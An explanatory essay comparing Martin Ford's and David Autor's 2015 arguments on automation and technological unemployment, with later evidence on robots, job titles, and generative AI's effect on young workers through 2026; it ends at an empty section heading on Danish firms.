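# Martin Ford and David Autor on automation and technological unemployment

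## Ford's case in 2015 for a future with too few jobs

Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines removing work faster than new work appears. Most economists have regarded it as a fear that never comes true. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur in California, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that this time it would, because information technology would leave too few jobs for the people who need them. The same year, David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued the opposite in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He wrote that automating one task raises the value of the tasks people still do (complementarity), and that much work is hard to automate because nobody can write down the rules for it (Polanyi's paradox).

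Ford came to the subject through his own business. In the 1990s his company shipped software on CD-ROMs with a printed manual, and he paid a small firm in Berkeley to handle this. Within a few years software had moved online and the Berkeley firm had closed, as he told Simon Worrall in *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?* (2015). He could not find a publisher for his first book on automation, which came out in 2009. The second won the *Financial Times* and McKinsey prize for business book of the year, though not all the judges accepted his remedies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?*. He announced an update, due in June 2026, in *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*.

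Americans had debated this before, between 1961 and 1966. In March 1964 a group of academics and journalists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a report called *The Triple Revolution*. They predicted that automated systems would soon produce almost unlimited output with hardly any workers, causing mass unemployment, and that demand for goods would then fall because people without wages could not buy them. They wanted an eventual guaranteed income. Four months later Johnson signed a bill creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission proved right. Ford himself recounts that unemployment fell from just over 5 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent by 1969.

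Ford describes the commission's founding and its slide into obscurity but leaves out its conclusion. He argues that *The Triple Revolution* was early rather than wrong, because it was written when computers were slow and unreliable. Anyone whose forecast has failed can say it was early, so Ford's case depends heavily on his account of what had changed by 2015.

### Why displaced workers would have nowhere to go

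Earlier machines were specialized. Farms employed nearly half of American workers in the late nineteenth century and under 2 percent by 2000, but tractors couldn't do factory or office work, so people moved into those jobs. When factories automated, people moved into services. Ford argued that information technology removes this option because it is a general-purpose technology, meaning that nearly every industry can use it. Farms, warehouses, shops and law firms would all need fewer people at roughly the same time.

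Ford expected automation to reach people with degrees too. Economists usually said that computers threaten "routine" work, which for Autor meant tasks whose steps can be fully written down as rules. Ford preferred the word "predictable". His test was whether another person could learn your job by studying a detailed record of everything you had done in it. If so, machine-learning software, which picks up patterns from examples without a programmer supplying the rules, might learn the job from the same record, and employers were already collecting such records in bulk. Radiologists train for at least thirteen years after high school, yet Ford thought it easy to imagine machines doing nearly all of their work. He told Worrall that automating a graduate's office job is much easier than building a robot to clean toilets. He considered nurses fairly safe, along with doctors who move around and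 deal with patients, but in O'Brien's *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job* (2015) he added that health care could not absorb everyone else.

Much of the support for this step consists of demonstrations of news-writing software, image recognition, and a robot that could stack boxes. In *Bursting the Optimistic Technology Bubble*, Selinger (2015) warned against generalizing from hand-picked cases, using law as the example. Software had taken over part of the document work in litigation, but areas of law that require experience or a choice between competing values looked much harder to automate.

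Ford next claimed that new industries would employ few people, because their founders build them around labor-saving technology from the start. Google and Facebook were his famous examples, but a humbler one, the film-rental kiosk company Redbox, shows the mechanism better. In 2010 Redbox ran 189 machines in the Chicago area with a staff of seven. Blockbuster, the chain of video shops that kiosks and online services replaced, had averaged about seven employees per shop at its peak, with dozens of shops around Chicago. People still rented films, but supplying them took a small fraction of the staff.

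If this argument holds, retraining will fail because there will be too few jobs for the people retrained. Ford thought many people would get the right education and skills and still not find secure work. He also saw signs of crowding in low-wage work. When McDonald's set out to hire 50,000 people in a single day in 2011, over a million applied.

The claim about new industries seems to be the weakest part of Ford's case. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pointed out in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015) that even if young firms hire few people, Ford had not explained why old industries could not hire more. Ford's book gives a partial answer, that old industries are automating too. He guessed that a typical fast food restaurant might eventually cut its staff by half, and he judged the American market too saturated for new restaurants to make up the loss. This reasoning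 works for fast food, but it holds for a whole economy only if people run out of things they would pay others to do. The Citizen's Income Trust, reviewing the book, asked whether Ford had fallen for the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out.

### The seven trends

Ford cited seven trends in the American economy as evidence that the change had already begun. One concerns the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. Another is job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs at the expense of those in the middle.

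| Trend | Ford's figures | Explanations other than technology |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnant wages | Typical weekly pay fell from $767 in 1973 to $664 in 2013, in 2013 dollars | Weaker unions and foreign trade; part of the gap between pay and productivity comes from using two different price indexes |
| Falling labor share | A slow decline from the mid-1970s and a steep one after 2000, while profits rose | Growth of the financial sector |
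| Fewer people in the labor force | Among those aged 25 to 54, participation fell from about 84.5% in 2000 to just over 81% in 2013 | The 2008 crisis, for about half of the fall; across all ages, also retirement and longer schooling |
| Weak job creation and slow recoveries | No net new jobs in the 2000s; employment regained its December 2007 level only in May 2014 | The 2008 financial crisis |
| Rising inequality | The top 1% received 95% of income gains from 2009 to 2012 | Tax cuts, deregulation, weaker unions, finance |
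| Poorer prospects for new graduates | Incomes of young workers with only a bachelor's degree fell nearly 15% from 2000 to 2010 | The recession, though the fall began before it |
| Polarization and part-time work | Four groups of mid-range occupations shrank from 57.3% of the workforce in 1979 to 45.7% in 2009 | Trade and offshoring, to a smaller extent; the recession, for part-time work |

Ford took the rival explanations seriously. He countered the trade explanation by noting that 82 percent of what Americans buy is produced entirely in the United States, and that imports from China came to less than 3 percent of consumer spending. He countered the political explanation with the example of Canada, where unions remained strong and inequality rose anyway. He treated finance as partly a product of computing, since nobody could run modern derivatives or automated trading without it. He concluded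 that information technology had played a "significant—though not necessarily dominant" part. Hanson's review attributes to him the stronger claim that automation was the main cause of every trend.

Timing is a problem even for the modest version of Ford's argument. Wages began to lag behind productivity in the mid-1970s, when, by his own account, the full impact of information technology was still far in the future. His account of that decade centers on an oil shock and a slowdown in innovation. So the trend he lists first began before the cause he proposes for it. He also said the case is most compelling when one considers all seven trends together, but they overlap a good deal. Wages that lag behind productivity and a falling labor share are close to being one fact measured twice. His best evidence is polarization, for which he could cite Autor, who had studied it for years and named the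 automation of routine work as its main driver.

Most of the list concerns pay and job quality. Only labor force participation and job creation directly concern the number of jobs, and those are the two that a deep recession had most recently hit.

### Losing the customers

Ford worried that the economy would lose customers as well as jobs, because most buyers get their money from wages.

This could happen without anyone acting foolishly, as a simple example shows. Suppose an economy has ten firms. Each pays its workers a total of $100 a week, and workers spend everything they earn, evenly across the ten firms. The owners of each firm also spend $20 a week, whatever they earn, and prices never change. A firm then buys machines that cut its weekly wage bill from $100 to $10. The example ignores the cost of the machines.

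| Weekly result per firm | Sales | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm automates | $120 | $100 | $20 |
| One firm automates: that firm | $111 | $10 | $101 |
| One firm automates: each of the other nine | $111 | $100 | $11 |
| All ten automate | $30 | $10 | $20 |

The first firm to automate multiplies its profit by five while the others lose a few sales, so they have a strong reason to automate too. Once they all have, profit is back where it started, sales are down by three quarters, and workers have lost a combined $900 a week.

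The result depends on two things the example holds fixed, prices and owners' spending. If firms compete and cut their prices, the remaining money buys more. If owners spend or invest what they save on wages, demand recovers, though for different goods and different buyers. Ford answered that the rich spend a smaller fraction of their income, since a wealthy person may buy a very nice car but will not buy thousands. Hanson replied that inequality had risen since 1970 without hurting total spending, which Ford attributed to borrowing that could not last. But Ford's own figure, that the top 5 percent of households already accounted for nearly 40 percent of consumer spending, suggests that demand can shift toward the rich without collapsing. By Hanson's account, Ford conceded that new industries might come to serve a super-rich elite, and called this "the most frightening scenario of all". That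 leaves two possible outcomes, a slump or an economy with little use for most of its people. The argument that a slump was coming was persuasive in large part because a slump would hurt owners too.

Ford's remedy was a basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult, whether or not they work. "The problem is that your job and income are packaged together", he said in an interview that the World Economic Forum republished, and a basic income would separate the two. He presented it as a market solution, with Friedrich Hayek as a forerunner. The state would hand out money and leave people to find housing and everything else in the private market. According to IEET's *Are We Heading for a Jobless Future?* (2015), a notice for a podcast interview, his version had tiers and incentives. By Hanson's account, Ford would have paid for it with higher taxes on the rich. Ford doubted that any of this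 would happen before a real crisis.

### What he predicted, and by when

The book gives few dates. Its firmest near-term forecast is for services, where Ford expected an explosion of automation over the following decade that could put millions of low-wage jobs at risk. Elsewhere he usually writes "eventually" or "someday". He was more specific in June 2015, when he told O'Brien that "it might be 10, 20 years" before there were not enough jobs for most people, though he again added "eventually". That points to somewhere between 2025 and 2035. He also said that if you look "50 years and beyond", you couldn't call any job safe for certain. This longer timescale applies to whether any work will remain that only people can do, rather than to the shortage of jobs.

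To support the shorter horizon, Ford cited an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who wrote in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had used their judgment to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended those labels to the rest. Hanson objected that they gave almost no justification for the labels and that the 47 percent figure came mainly from the labels. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might become technically able to do. They did not forecast how many of those jobs employers would automate or how many new jobs would appear, so the figure is not a prediction of 47 percent unemployment. Ford fairly described the occupations as ones that "may be vulnerable", but he did not object when Worrall put it to him that robots would take 47 percent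 of the world's jobs.

Hanson accepted that machines would probably take nearly all jobs in the long run, but he disagreed that this would happen soon. He argued that computer prices had dropped enormously for seventy years while machines displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate, which suggested that jobs are spread out evenly by how much computing power it takes to replace them. He saw no sign that a large group of jobs was about to become replaceable. He had also asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come toward human ability in twenty years. They usually said 5 to 10 percent of the way, from which he calculated that many subfields needed another two to four centuries. Later progress in AI has made that extrapolation look poor. Even in 2015 it missed part of Ford's case, since Ford expected trouble from specialized software and thought human-level AI was far off. Hanson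 bet $1,200 at 12 to 1 that the labor share would not fall below 40 percent by 2025.

Ford responded to Hanson in May 2015 on the podcast *Review the Future*, according to IEET. His book already contained a general reply to arguments from the historical record. He pointed out that until the first powered flight, all the evidence in history showed that people could not fly in machines heavier than air. He wrote that the technology that arrives is what matters, and that nobody can predict it from economic history. This is a reasonable defense against the claim that mass unemployment cannot happen, but it gives no reason to expect mass unemployment in any particular decade.

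### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason for thinking that people would still have work even if machines became better than people at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, each party should do the work that requires it to give up the least, even if another party is better at all of it.

*Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, November 2026) illustrates comparative advantage with two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, so she gives up 2 carrots for each banana. Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, so he gives up 4. A new technology then makes Adam ten times as productive, so he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He can now grow more of either crop than Betty, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana and she still gives up 2. If she trades him a banana for 3 carrots, each of them ends up with one more carrot than by growing everything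 alone, so Betty still has work even though Adam is better at growing both.

Ford's answer was that machines can be copied. Adam has to choose between carrots and bananas because there is only one of him. If Adam were software, his owner could run a second copy for the bananas without giving up any carrots. In his chapters on robotics, Ford described how a factory could train one Baxter, a robot of the time, by moving its arms through a task, and then copy the skill to its other Baxters with a USB device.

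Hendrickson defends the principle by arguing that a copy still needs a computer to run on. Let *w* be the wage, *c* the price of a unit of computing power, *L* the amount of a task that a worker completes per unit of labor, and *A* the amount that an AI completes per unit of computing power. Employers choose the worker when *w*/*L* is less than *c*/*A*. Running more AI agents increases demand for computing power, which raises *c* relative to wages until people are the cheaper choice for some task. He adds that the list of tasks can grow, because people in a richer economy divide work more finely and invent new goods, and cheap labor gives firms a reason to find uses for it.

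His condition means that an employer will hire the worker only if *w* is below *c* × *L*/*A*. Say a worker writes 2 reports an hour, and an AI writes 100 on an hour of computing that costs $50. The worker gets the job only at a wage under $1 an hour. Comparative advantage holds in this example, but nobody could live on that wage. Hendrickson grants that the principle is little comfort if everyone lives at subsistence. He places his hope in firms' choice between investing in automation and investing in new labor-intensive tasks, which depends on the return to each.

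Critics of the principle raise the same problem. "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat", as one participant put it in a discussion of *agi will not make labor worthless*. The usual precedent is the horse. Once tractors and motor vehicles could do nearly everything a horse did, the American horse population fell 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Unlike horses, people have savings and votes, but these protect them in a different way from a market wage. Some people may also stop looking for work at the wages on offer, and the unemployment rate would not count them. Leukhina (2026), in *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, uses a simple model of comparative advantage to show how this could happen.

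So the disagreement is about *c*, the price of computing power. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* defends the optimistic view only on the condition that something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on energy for data centers. With such a limit, *c* rises as AI improves, and wages need not fall. If builders can keep adding capacity at a steady or falling price, each improvement in AI lowers the most that an employer will pay a person for the same task. Unless new and better-paid tasks appear fast enough, that maximum can fall below the cost of food and rent.

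## Autor's case in 2015 for continued employment

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) sets out to explain why two centuries of labor-saving machines have not left most people without work. He begins by observing that most jobs combine many tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them.

Autor illustrated complementarity, the rise in value of the tasks left to people, with a model from development economics. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the result. The theory is named after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

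Suppose a process has five steps and fails if any step fails. A worker does the fifth step and could raise their reliability from 90 to 99 percent. The table gives the chance that the process succeeds, before and after machines make the other four steps more reliable.

| Reliability of each of the other four steps | Worker at 90% | Worker at 99% | Gain from the worker's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
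| 90% | 0.5905 | 0.6495 | 0.059 |
| 99% | 0.8645 | 0.9510 | 0.086 |

If the finished product sells for $1,000, the same improvement by the same worker is worth $59 per attempt before the machines arrive and $86 afterwards.

This works only while a person does the fifth step. If a machine does it too, the gain goes to whoever owns the machine. The example also leaves out the people who used to do the other four steps. A firm that needed five workers for each production line now needs one, so it keeps all its staff only if it sells five times as much. The model explains why the remaining work gains value, but the number of jobs depends on how much customers buy.

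### When workers gain

According to Autor, whether workers benefit from automation depends on which tasks they do, how easily other people can enter their occupation, and how demand responds to price and income.

A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread. Someone who can drive one may earn more, but not if thousands of others can quickly learn to do the same. Autor's extreme example was real estate brokers, whose average earnings did not rise with house prices because so many more people became brokers.

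When automation raises productivity, employment in an industry can rise or fall depending on demand. Bessen (2015) reported in *Toil and Technology* that nineteenth-century power looms removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth. Output had to grow about fiftyfold to employ the same number of weavers, yet factory weaving jobs increased because cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities. Farm jobs, by contrast, declined as farms became much more productive and households spent a smaller share of their income on food.

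In discussing farming, Autor argued that people spent the money they saved on food elsewhere. In the 1920s, cars ruined the trades that had served horses, but roadside motels and fast food grew up to serve drivers. People with rising incomes also buy more restaurant meals, haircuts and cleaning, which technology had barely changed. These services can keep employing people only if customers keep buying them as they become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one thing to another when relative prices change, must not exceed one.

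He also calculated that an average American worker in 2015 could match the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Hardly anyone chooses to work so little, so wants have grown along with productivity. This is a good answer to the idea that people will run out of things to buy, but a weaker one to Ford, who expected machines to supply the new things as well. For example, spending that moves from farms to restaurants creates jobs only if restaurants still need staff.

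### The bank tellers

Autor's main example, bank tellers, came from Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, but the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Tellers became a smaller share of the labor force because it grew faster.

Cash machines let banks run each branch with fewer people. In the average urban market, tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. For every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers in total, there were now 143 with 1,859, a small net loss. Autor added that deregulation had also allowed banks to open more branches, so cheaper staffing explains only part of the growth. Tellers also came to spend less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers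 and selling them credit cards, loans and investments.

The number of tellers has since fallen by about two fifths. In the 2012 edition of *Tellers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 560,000 in 2010 and expected the number to grow by 1 percent over the decade. The bureau's estimate for 2025 was 339,200, and it projected a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The decline had probably begun before Autor's end date, because a separate bureau survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, found 607,960 tellers.

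The bureau blames online banking, which has reduced the number of branches, and newer machines that reduce the number of tellers in each. Cash machines had automated a task inside branches that customers still needed to visit, but phones made those visits unnecessary. Once customers stopped coming in, a teller's skill at selling them a loan lost much of its value, even though no machine had replaced it. The O-ring argument depends on the remaining human step staying in the process, but here that step was often dropped.

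Teller pay has followed a different trend from the number of teller jobs. The median teller earned 71 percent of the median for all American workers in 2010 and 84 percent in 2025. That would fit Autor's claim that the remaining tasks gain value, although banks may just have kept their more experienced staff.

Autor had warned against treating the tellers as typical, and their decline does not refute his claim about total employment, since former tellers can work elsewhere. But the example supports a much weaker conclusion than readers often drew from it, because a machine can help an occupation for decades before another technology shrinks it.

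### Routine, abstract and manual tasks

To predict which tasks computers would take, Autor used a framework he had published with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003. The three economists classed bookkeeping arithmetic, filing and repetitive assembly as routine, because programmers could spell out every step. As computing became cheaper, employers had more reason to hand such tasks to machines.

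They divided the rest into abstract and manual tasks. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, intuition, creativity or persuasion, and are common in management and the professions. Manual tasks require people to adapt to their surroundings, recognize what they see and hear, or deal with others in person. Cleaners, security guards and home health aides do many manual tasks.

Routine tasks are concentrated in jobs with middling pay, so Autor expected computers to cause job polarization. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. The share of middle-wage jobs also fell in all sixteen European countries for which he gave figures, by between 5 and 15 percentage points from 1993 to 2010. American politics can't easily explain a decline in so many countries, though the wide range suggests that computers were not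 the only cause.

Autor used his three conditions to explain why pay in low-paid jobs had mostly not risen, even though the number of those jobs was growing.

| | Abstract tasks | Manual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Help from computers | Strong: cheap information leaves more time for judgment | Weak: the work involves little information |
| Demand | Has more than kept pace with output | Responds little to price, but grows with incomes |
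| Entry by other workers | Slow: training often takes five to ten years | Easy: people who lose middle-skill jobs can move in |
| Expected effect on pay | A clear rise | Little or no lasting rise |

The record roughly fits Autor's argument. Pay for manual work rose in the 1990s, when employers were short of workers, and fell after 2000 even as such jobs multiplied. Autor had a "strong hunch" that people pushed out of middle-skill jobs were competing for manual ones. Ford described similar competition for jobs at McDonald's. The two men largely agreed that information technology had made many jobs worse.

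Autor found the years after 2000 harder to explain. Employment in highly skilled occupations should have kept growing quickly, but its growth slowed. In the 1980s, the occupations losing ground had all ranked below about the 45th percentile of skill, as measured by their pay in 1979. By the 2000s, some ranked above the 75th. Autor doubted that machines had begun to do professional work, because business investment in computers and software had not surged. He put more weight on the collapse of the dot-com boom, the financial crisis and competition from China. Ford had played down trade because Chinese imports made up so little of what Americans buy. Autor's research with David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found substantial job losses in the American industries that competed with those imports, which can happen even when imports are a small share of national spending.

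Autor also predicted that polarization would not continue indefinitely. Radiology technicians, electricians, plumbers and nurse practitioners combine technical routines with judgment and personal contact. He thought employers would find it hard to give the technical part of these jobs to a machine and the rest to a low-paid worker without a large drop in quality. His prediction depended on schools and training programs producing enough people with both kinds of skill. He pointed to the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to the decline of farm work by making high school universal. Autor worried more about a shortage of suitable workers than about the shortage of jobs that Ford thought would make retraining fail.

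### Polanyi's paradox and two ways around it

Autor's case depends on Polanyi's paradox, which he named after Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Autor's examples of tasks people can do without being able to fully explain how include breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognizing a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and coming up with a hypothesis. Arithmetic and formal logic are easier for computers because people invented them as explicit procedures.

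Autor saw two ways for engineers to get around the problem. One is to simplify the surroundings until a machine no longer needs much flexibility. Robots install windshields on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but technicians replace broken windshields. In warehouses that used equipment from Kiva Systems, a company Amazon bought in 2012, robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who picked out the goods. Autor gave Google's self-driving car as another example and likened it to a train on invisible tracks. The car compared what its sensors detected with detailed maps that people had prepared by hand, and its human operator had to take over when it met an unexpected detour.

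The alternative is machine learning, which Autor illustrated with the task of recognizing a chair. A programmer might start by requiring legs, a seat, a back and arms, and then discover that some chairs have no back or arms. If the programmer loosens the requirements, the program starts to accept small tables. A learning system instead analyzes thousands of labeled pictures and estimates which features make an object more likely to be a chair.

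Autor found machine learning tools "uncannily accurate at times", usually only so-so, and occasionally baffling. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered a question about US cities with Toronto. Google had used 16,000 processors to identify cats in videos. More fundamentally, he argued that a chair is something made for sitting on, and that software that learns from pictures may never grasp such purposes, however many pictures it has. Yet he called these systems prototypes and acknowledged that some researchers expected them to match or exceed people as data and computing power grew.

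Here Autor and Ford were considering the same technology. Machine learning uses the kind of records on which Ford had based his test for a vulnerable job. If it performed well enough, doing nonroutine tasks would no longer protect workers from automation. Autor's employment forecast therefore depended on a judgment about engineering that he could not settle with labor market evidence.

Several readers thought Autor was wrong. The economist Brad DeLong responded to an earlier version of the argument in *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, published by Equitable Growth. He expected machines to break eggs and identify birds before long. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET in October 2015, also doubted that Polanyi's paradox would keep protecting human work. By 2018 the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind was arguing that economists had severely underestimated what machines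 could do. He proposed a broader hypothesis about machine capabilities that includes the 2003 framework as a special case.

### What Autor conceded

Autor wrote that no economic law ensures that every adult can earn a living from "sound mind and good character". If machines did make labor superfluous, he expected great wealth and a bitter fight over who owned it, because most people's income depends on their labor being scarce. He discussed models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which robots enrich one generation of owners and leave their successors poorer. In these models, a suitable tax on capital would fix the problem. Autor accepted that rapid automation might call for a broad policy response, and noted that even the 1966 commission had recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families.

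Autor went further in a companion chapter, *Paradox of Abundance* (2015), reporting that American men with only a high school diploma earned about 15 percent less in 2012 than in 1979, after inflation, and that high school dropouts earned over 25 percent less. Workers without degrees had become scarcer over that period, which should have raised their pay, so employers' demand for them must have fallen. Between 1979 and 2008, employment rates among men aged 25 to 39 with no more than a high school education dropped by 7 to 10 percentage points, and by far more among Black men. Many of these men could probably still have found work at some wage, but Autor wrote that if low pay had driven them out of the labor market, this "may be operationally equivalent to technological unemployment".

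This is a large concession because it means that total employment can hold up while something very like Ford's forecast comes true for one group, and that the unemployment rate will not reflect it. Autor noted that there was still no direct evidence linking the falling labor share to machines replacing workers, and he did not treat the point as proof that machines were responsible. In the journal paper he sided with the economist Herbert Simon, who had written in 1966 that the world's economic problems for the next generation would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

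### Whom Autor was answering

Autor did not write his paper as a reply to Ford, whose name appears in neither the conclusion nor the reference list. He quoted Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, MIT colleagues who warned in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that there had never been a worse time to have only ordinary skills. In a footnote he cited Frey and Osborne for the view that almost anything could now be automated. His conclusion mentions only "dismal prophesies", without naming who made them.

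Autor made similar arguments in public. In February 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave the framing remarks at a forum of The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group in Washington. Autor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers then attacked their thesis so effectively that the Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015) likened the panel to a mugging. Autor also debated McAfee on NPR, according to Afflictor's *The New Industries And Companies…Will Only Use People*.

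Ford and Autor do not appear to have debated each other directly, but both spoke at the World Summit on Technological Unemployment in New York in September 2015. Autor discussed his paper on a panel that Irving Wladawsky-Berger moderated, and BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, listed Ford among the speakers who endorsed that policy. Reason's *Will Robots Lead to Widespread Joblessness and Economic Inequality?* records a formal debate in January 2020 between Ford and Antony Sammeroff of the Scottish Libertarian Party.

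Autor's argument did not require him to answer Ford's claim that new industries hire too few people. He did quote a 1961 *TIME* article that made the same complaint about the new industries of that day. The quotation shows that the worry is old, but a claim that was wrong in 1961 could still be right in 2015. He came closest to answering Ford in a footnote on Jeffrey Lin's study of newly listed occupations in the 1980s and 1990s. Many involved new technology, such as web development, and others were personal services, such as working as a private chef. Autor described the new kinds of job but did not say how many people held them, which was what Ford's objection concerned.

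## What happened to jobs from 2015 to 2026

Apart from the pandemic, the United States had no mass job loss between 2015 and 2022. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment averaged 5.3 percent in 2015 and 3.7 percent in 2019. It jumped to nearly 15 percent in April 2020, when much of the economy shut down, and averaged 3.6 percent in 2022. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better check on Ford's forecast. That share rose from about 77 percent in 2015 to about 80 percent in 2019, and was back at about 80 percent in 2022. Ford had listed falling labor force participation in this age group as one of his seven trends, but the fall ended around the time his book came out.

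### Robots and new job titles

National totals can hide damage to particular places. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured how industrial robots affected local employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly each industry was adding them. American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected local jobs, so the economists used robot adoption by the same industries in Europe.

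Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. After accounting for other zones' gains from cheaper goods, they estimated that it lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the national loss came to about two jobs per thousand adults. The unemployment rate often moves by more than that in a year. Car plants and other heavy users of robots are concentrated in a few regions, which bore most of the harm. The local estimate is more reliable than the national one, which depends on assumptions about trade between zones. The local estimate supports Ford on substitution, where a machine takes over a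 worker's task, because new work in the exposed zones did not make up for the jobs lost there.

Autor's 2015 paper did not estimate how many people hold new kinds of job. In *New Frontiers* (2024), he, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared the lists of job titles that the Census Bureau compiled between 1940 and 2018, and estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. They also matched occupations to patents, and found that new titles tended to appear faster where inventions complemented what an occupation produced than where they automated its tasks.

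This is strong evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work. It is weaker evidence against Ford, because it covers 78 years and he was arguing that the process had recently changed. The team also found, in Ford's favor, that automation's damage to demand for labor had grown since about 1980, while the boost from complementary inventions had not.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

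Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or actions from instructions, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The most discussed evidence of its effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up.

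Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. The three economists see no sign of widespread job loss in these figures.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

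An obvious alternative explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Employers often respond to higher borrowing costs by hiring fewer beginners. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The economists tested interest rates, remote work and education as explanations by comparing the most and least exposed occupations after adjusting for each.

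| Adjustment | Employment gap at ages 22–25, most exposed against least exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Over-hiring also explains little of the gap, which hardly changes when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

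A broader pandemic boom explains more of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, reversing that rise and ending about 17 points below its relative level in 2018 and 2019.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, which is the most serious problem for an AI explanation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, and the payroll data cannot separate these explanations.

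It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's clients, who tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain part of that disagreement.

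Two of the more detailed results bear directly on Autor's argument. The economists used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people ask its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell where people mostly handed tasks over, but where Claude mostly helped, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Mid-career and senior employment also grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to write down. This is what one would expect from Polanyi's paradox, though all of these results are correlations.

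Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they left or lost their jobs at a faster rate. Base pay barely changed for those who had jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, follows new graduates rather than occupations and finds a worse effect on pay. Among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they took work in lower-paying sectors.

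### Firms that adopted AI in Denmark

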